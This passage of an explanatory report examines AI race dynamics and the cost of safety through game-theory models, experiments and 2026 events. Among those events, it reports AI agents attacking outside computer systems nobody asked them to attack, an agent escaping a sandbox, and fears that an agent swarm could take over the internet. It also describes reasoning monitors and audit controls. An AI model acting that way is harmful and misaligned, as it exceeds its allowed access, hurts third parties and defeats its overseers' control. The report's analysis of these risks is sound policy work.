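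The two models give different predictions about how rivals respond when one firm shows restraint. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm can credibly commit to moving cautiously, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small amount of restraint by slowing down if the prize is large compared with the rest of what they have at stake, and by speeding up if it is small.

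### People and language models in the race

All of these results assume that developers calculate their best strategy. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave. Its game resembles the model in *To regulate or not* (2019), in which safe developers pay an extra cost and move more slowly.

Participants played in pairs. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5. The race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round, so it averaged nine rounds. Over nine rounds, a player who always chose Safe would advance 9 steps, and one who always chose Unsafe 13.5.

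Choosing Unsafe also earned a player more in every round. Against a Safe opponent, for example, it earned 2.4, while Safe would have earned 1. But the main reward was a prize of 100 for the player in front at the end, shared in a tie. The winner, but not the loser, then risked losing everything. The probability was the proportion of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

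These rules give players a strong incentive to cheat a little. If both players choose Safe for nine rounds, each gets 9 points plus half the prize, or 59. A player who chooses Unsafe once, against an opponent who never does, wins by half a step. Even with the maximum risk set at 90%, that player has only a 10% chance of losing everything, and the expected payoff is about 99.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. People did not choose Unsafe significantly less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The most reliable was that people were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. Players who were behind also tended to choose Unsafe more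 often than players who were ahead.

The paper takes its title from the result about falling behind, which is weaker than the result about copying. Among pairs who had both just played Safe, the effect of a player's position was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, being ahead did not make them more cautious. This analysis was exploratory, so someone should repeat the experiment with the effect of falling behind as the registered prediction. The game also leaves out the hazard externality, because a setback hurts only the player who took the risk. People might behave differently if they risked a shared catastrophe.

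Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game and added races with up to five players. They first checked whether the models understood the game. Models could often recall the rules but not keep track of the race or calculate expected payoffs. Relabelling the two actions or supplying correct arithmetic could change a model's later choices, even though the rules stayed the same.

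The seven models Pham and colleagues tested did not share a strategy. Models that chose Unsafe about equally often could still respond quite differently to an opponent's moves or to falling behind. Adding players had no consistent effect. The researchers limit their conclusions to the models and prompts they tested, and do not treat the models as substitutes for human participants. The results therefore give little reason to use language models to predict how companies would behave in a race.

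### When self-interest favours restraint

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that a moratorium on superintelligence could be in a state's own interest. In its model, two states each choose to race or pause. A state that wins after racing causes a catastrophe 15% of the time, while one that wins after pausing never does. A safe win is worth 1, and both states lose C in a catastrophe, where C can be greater than 1. Losing to a safe rival is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage.

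For two equally capable states, pausing is the best response to a rival that pauses if

C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × 0.5 − 1

where σ represents uncertainty about whether and how superintelligence can be built. If the winner takes everything (W = 1) and σ is 0.1, the threshold is about 1.6. A second formula gives the cost at which a state should pause even if its rival races, which is about 8.9. Below 1.6, both states race. Between the two values, each wants to pause only if the other does, so the problem is one of trust. Above 8.9, both pause without needing any agreement.

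A smaller winner's advantage makes restraint easier. With W = 0.7, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. More uncertainty also helps, because neither state can be confident that racing would bring victory. Unequal states have a further problem, because the leader may prefer to pause while the weaker state sees a chance to overtake it.

Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that they treat each state as a single actor making one decision, and that the lack of ways to verify an agreement could still prevent a moratorium. Their payoffs also make a moratorium more attractive by assuming that if both states pause, one of them still gets superintelligence, with no risk. This is closer to slow, perfectly safe development than to a ban, and a state that had to give up superintelligence for decades would need a stronger reason to stop.

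Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that a worse catastrophe does nothing to deter either player from deploying AGI first. In the model, the first player to deploy gets most of AGI's value if it is safe, and both players suffer equally if it isn't. When a player compares leading with following, the expected loss from catastrophe appears on both sides and cancels out. If each player believes its own system is safer than its rival's, a worse catastrophe even gives it more reason to deploy first.

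Tan disagrees with Roussel and colleagues about what happens when one player holds back. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and the rival will deploy anyway, with the same chance of disaster. Roussel and colleagues allow for a rival that pauses too, in which case restraint reduces the danger. Tan tries to reduce the incentive to deploy first by making developers liable for unsafe deployment or having the winner share the prize. If the follower received half the value, going first would bring no advantage.

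Whether a rival will reciprocate depends partly on what it can see. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can stop developing a technology at any time, and further development creates the danger. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and both know that the other is rational, there is a limit to how far they will go. If they learn of a stop too slowly, racing until disaster can be an equilibrium. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets firms pause and restart while safety research catches up. They race when the danger is low and hold back when it is high, even if no government tells them to. In between, either racing or restraint can sustain itself. Hidden progress makes restraint harder, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

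This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information can be dangerous. But teams in their model choose their level of safety only once, so learning that a rival is close can only affect how much safety they give up. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to each other's moves, so they can reward restraint. Monitoring whether a competitor has paused could therefore be useful even if publishing its exact capabilities is not.

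### What the models leave open

These models are most useful for showing which incentives matter. In nearly all of them, a larger prize for finishing first makes restraint harder, and a limit on everyone does more than a sacrifice by one developer. They also show what is worth finding out, such as how quickly a lab would notice that a rival had broken an agreement, or whether safety research keeps pace when computing power gets cheaper.

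These models can't be used to estimate the size of the alignment tax, because it is one of their inputs. Armstrong and colleagues assume that each unit of safety reduces capability by one unit, and Jensen and colleagues vary θ without measuring it. The risk figures are no better founded. Gan took the 75% from a scenario, and Roussel and colleagues based their 15% on surveys of researchers' opinions.

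## What companies and governments have done

Companies normally pay for safety because customers pay less for a product they believe is unsafe, courts can make its maker compensate the people it injures, and regulators can fine the maker or keep the product off the market. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) suggests that such pressures prevent a race to the bottom in industries like pharmaceuticals, where speed is also valuable.

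They expected market pressure, liability and regulation all to be weaker for AI. Customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, and the company that built it may not know either. Much of the harm could fall on people who never bought the product, and a large enough disaster would cost more than the company or its insurer could pay. Regulators need a detailed understanding of the technology, and companies can move to countries with looser rules. If progress is very rapid, lawsuits and lost sales may come too late to change what developers do.

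Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety. It helps if they trust each other, if they all gain a lot from cooperating, and if they all suffer when nobody does. It also helps if a company loses little by being cautious alone and gains little by exploiting the caution of others. Their analysis assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, which isn't true in every market. Late entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from what its customers wanted.

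### DALL·E 2 and its rivals

Leike's post *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* describes an early case. OpenAI launched its image generator, DALL·E 2, with conservative safeguards that interfered with some legitimate uses. Two rivals, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, launched with fewer safeguards, and more people adopted them.

Leike warned that this is only a correlation, since the products differed in several other ways. For example, anyone could download Stable Diffusion and run it on their own computer, which would have attracted users whatever DALL·E 2 allowed. The case fits the theory that customers avoid products with a performance tax, but nobody can tell from it how many users OpenAI lost because of its safeguards.

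### Exceptions for competition

The leading developers publish safety frameworks, which describe the precautions they will take as their models become more dangerous. Some of these frameworks allow for less caution if competitors are less cautious. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework under which it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would not do this lightly and would keep its safeguards at "a level more protective". In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind also warned that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

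Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once committed the company to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them. Anthropic withdrew that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In the new policy, it justified the change by arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the world could end up less safe.

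This reasoning has merit. A company that pays the alignment tax alone may lose its influence over the technology without making anyone safer, and conditional promises can support cooperation if companies can see what their rivals are doing. But OpenAI's clause lets OpenAI judge whether a rival's safeguards are "comparable", and a company under commercial pressure has an incentive to decide that they aren't. One careless release could also give several companies an excuse to relax their safeguards at the same time.

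### The first pauses

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had two reasons to slow down. Early evidence suggested that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's threshold for critical hacking ability. Separately, in what became known as the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models.)

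OpenAI delayed Astra and stopped some of its frontier training for two weeks. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that the largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold, while smaller runs and product work continued. OpenAI said it had "incurred great cost" in adding new safeguards.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reports that monitoring the models' reasoning adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run whatever is being monitored. Leike had thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market because customers would leave. But OpenAI's monitoring covers only its riskiest work, and The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company won't bill customers for it. OpenAI can therefore absorb the cost for a while without raising its prices.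 A company with thinner margins might find that harder.

Anthropic said at the time that it did not need to slow down, but by early September it had paused training too, after incidents involving its own agents. OpenAI halted work on its most capable models again that month, when an agent escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment for training and testing. OpenAI later said this second pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

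Some people in the industry credited the pauses to an open letter from employees of AI companies, which Fortune (2026) says both companies endorsed within hours. Employees are a plausible fourth force, since the companies compete for a small number of researchers. But both companies had just suffered embarrassing failures, so the letter's effect is hard to separate from that of the failures. A well-known commentator who posts as Roon welcomed the pauses but asked the companies to act next time "proactively before there's any absurd loss of control events".

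### Amodei's call to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was the Hugging Face incident. Amodei feared that within 6–12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

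He had not supported earlier calls for a pause. He argued that developers could have done little with extra time in 2023, because the models were too weak to show the behaviour that worried people. Current models do show it, he said, so researchers could learn a lot from an extra year or two. His argument concerns when the alignment tax improves safety the most, and it resembles Cotton-Barratt's idea that the necessary spending peaks at a certain level of capability.

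Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Every leading company gives outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised within a day to match that commitment, and that Elon Musk, who runs the rival company xAI, posted "Dario is right". Agreeing to admit evaluators is a fairly small concession, and it doesn't require a company to delay anything. It may still be valuable, because no agreement on speed will last if companies can't check that the others are keeping to it.

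The second step faces a legal obstacle because competitors who agree to slow down may be breaking antitrust law. Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver to let companies discuss slowing down. The European Union abolished individual exemptions of this kind in 2004, so companies there cannot request an equivalent waiver.

Altman accepted that a greater focus on safety would have downsides but thought it worthwhile, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). However, Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the talk of slowing down had worried some startups that buy from Anthropic and OpenAI. These customers may want safe models, but they also want the better models they were expecting.

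### Anthropic's delay

Amodei announced more expensive measures on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights (its parameters) from theft. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on making later models more capable. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the pretraining delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

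He called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American developers are usually within a few months of each other, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds a year. But the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used, estimated with its model that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2–3 days, according to Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Lifland thought this estimate was slightly too low.

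Both assessments could be right. Research continues during the six weeks, so Anthropic can presumably use better methods when pretraining starts and make up most of the delay. A competitor might still get six extra weeks to win customers, in which case Anthropic's time-to-deployment tax would be sizeable even though the world gained only a few days. But Lifland's estimate measures only time, so it leaves out the reduction in risk if Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its next model harder to steal and better aligned.

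The 14-day wait could matter more, though it sounds smaller. If Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress, the group estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants a law to require a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days. If that began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement in a model, the estimated delays would be about two months for AI research and 3.5–5 months for white-collar work. These estimates are medians of very wide distributions, and they depend on a model of how AI speeds up its own development that nobody has been able to test.

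OpenAI replied the same day with *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a common rule limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, and setting the first threshold by whether people can still monitor what models do.

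As Constantin points out, the proposal does not specify the level of the first limit, who would check compliance, or the penalty for breaking the rules. Companies are most likely to disagree about these points. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* expected OpenAI to find it hard to get every frontier developer to agree on a method.

### The dispute over unilateral restraint

Amodei rejects stopping altogether. He thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are too large to give up, and that developers can make AI safe if they are careful enough. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that careful developers could make AI safe.

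He also thinks a successful company can lead others to behave better, which he calls a "Race to the Top". His main example is recruitment. When new employees join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He reports that after a few of these conversations, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. If he is right, a company that takes on the alignment tax recovers part of it by attracting better staff, and its rivals start to take on the tax too.

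A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong post, used hypothetical numbers to argue against stopping alone. In the example, things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic develops advanced AI quickly, but only a 60% chance if anyone else does. If Anthropic stops and others don't, the chance of a disaster rises from 20% to 40%. Under these assumptions, Anthropic can consistently ask everyone to slow down while refusing to stop alone.

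This argument depends on Anthropic being safer than its competitors, and every company can believe that about itself. It also assumes that rivals would continue at the same speed if Anthropic stopped. Gan's model suggests that they might slow down somewhat because they would face less competition. The argument also compares only stopping and racing, but a company can give up part of its lead, which is closer to what Anthropic has done.

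Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, makes a different argument against the race to the top. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic is running two races, one towards superintelligence and one towards better safety, and drawing others into both. If even the best company's safety practices are badly inadequate, the gains in safety don't justify speeding up the race to superintelligence. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field, and that a company can still influence others from second place, though less strongly. The two therefore disagree largely about how good the best company's safety practices are.

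Lifland wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious about an agreement. If China refused and seemed determined to race, Lifland would want American companies to resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, so a purely domestic slowdown could not be enough. Amodei seems much more optimistic about what a year or two, used well, could achieve. The American lead could cover most of a year or two of extra alignment work, but ten years of it would require an international agreement.

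Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much the company gave up. Another commenter on the LessWrong post asked whether it had finished pretraining one group of models and planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Someone replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. That is some reassurance, but measuring the delay requires knowing when pretraining would otherwise have begun, and Anthropic may not have had a firm date.

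The motives are just as hard to judge. Amodei published his essay less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut, when a delay might have alarmed investors but a reputation for caution might have pleased them. He thinks responsible behaviour attracts staff and sometimes customers, so a purely self-interested company could have made the same choice. OpenAI's record is also mixed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Altman put off the company's stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". It also reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, and that its executives had reportedly dismissed safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. When OpenAI announced its August pause, Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge called it "the case for safety by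 press release", according to tbreak.

### The White House accord

A common rule would make these questions less important, because a company's motives hardly matter if it has to comply. The closest thing to one so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. President Trump signed it with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, and with Brockman for OpenAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

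1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure that they do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

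All of this adds to the development tax, which the signatories agreed to take on together. But the accord creates no legal requirements or penalties and sets no limit on speed. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as the companies accepting responsibility. Gan concludes that audits without a speed limit leave most of the danger in place.

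### Bills before Congress

In his November essay, Amodei proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, the waiting period described above, and government power to block the training or release of models that pose an unacceptable risk. He wants states to remain free to impose stricter rules in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness. Lifland supports the power to block models but expects bitter arguments over its use, because nobody yet knows how to measure the risks well. He would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research.

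Congress had three major proposals before it in early December, and had passed none of them. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations of frontier models, and let the government stop dangerous ones. They differ in the costs they would impose on American developers:

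| Proposal | Main cost to developers |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Evaluations and the risk of a blocked model, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Waiting for approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the company, liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties, and possible limits on the growth of capabilities |

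The MONITOR Act would impose a time-to-deployment tax on every company with an advanced model, so none would lose its place to an American rival by waiting. But a rule about releases would not in itself slow a company's research with models it keeps private. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the common rule in Gan's model because it could limit speed directly. Its liability clause would also make developers pay for some of the harm they cause to others, though no court could collect the full cost of a catastrophe from a bankrupt company. Most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start, while Amodei feared that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within 6–12 months.

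Foreign competitors are a harder problem for all three. A rule about releases might cover a Chinese model sold in the United States, but no American regulator can inspect a laboratory in China or tell it to wait. Amodei proposes slowing Chinese developers by restricting their access to advanced chips, and using part of the American lead for safety. He has also welcomed a new hotline through which the United States and China can report AI incidents to each other. The hotline could help build trust, but it does not commit either country to slowing down. In August, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters it was important to start building tools for coordinating the pace of development "across labs and across countries".
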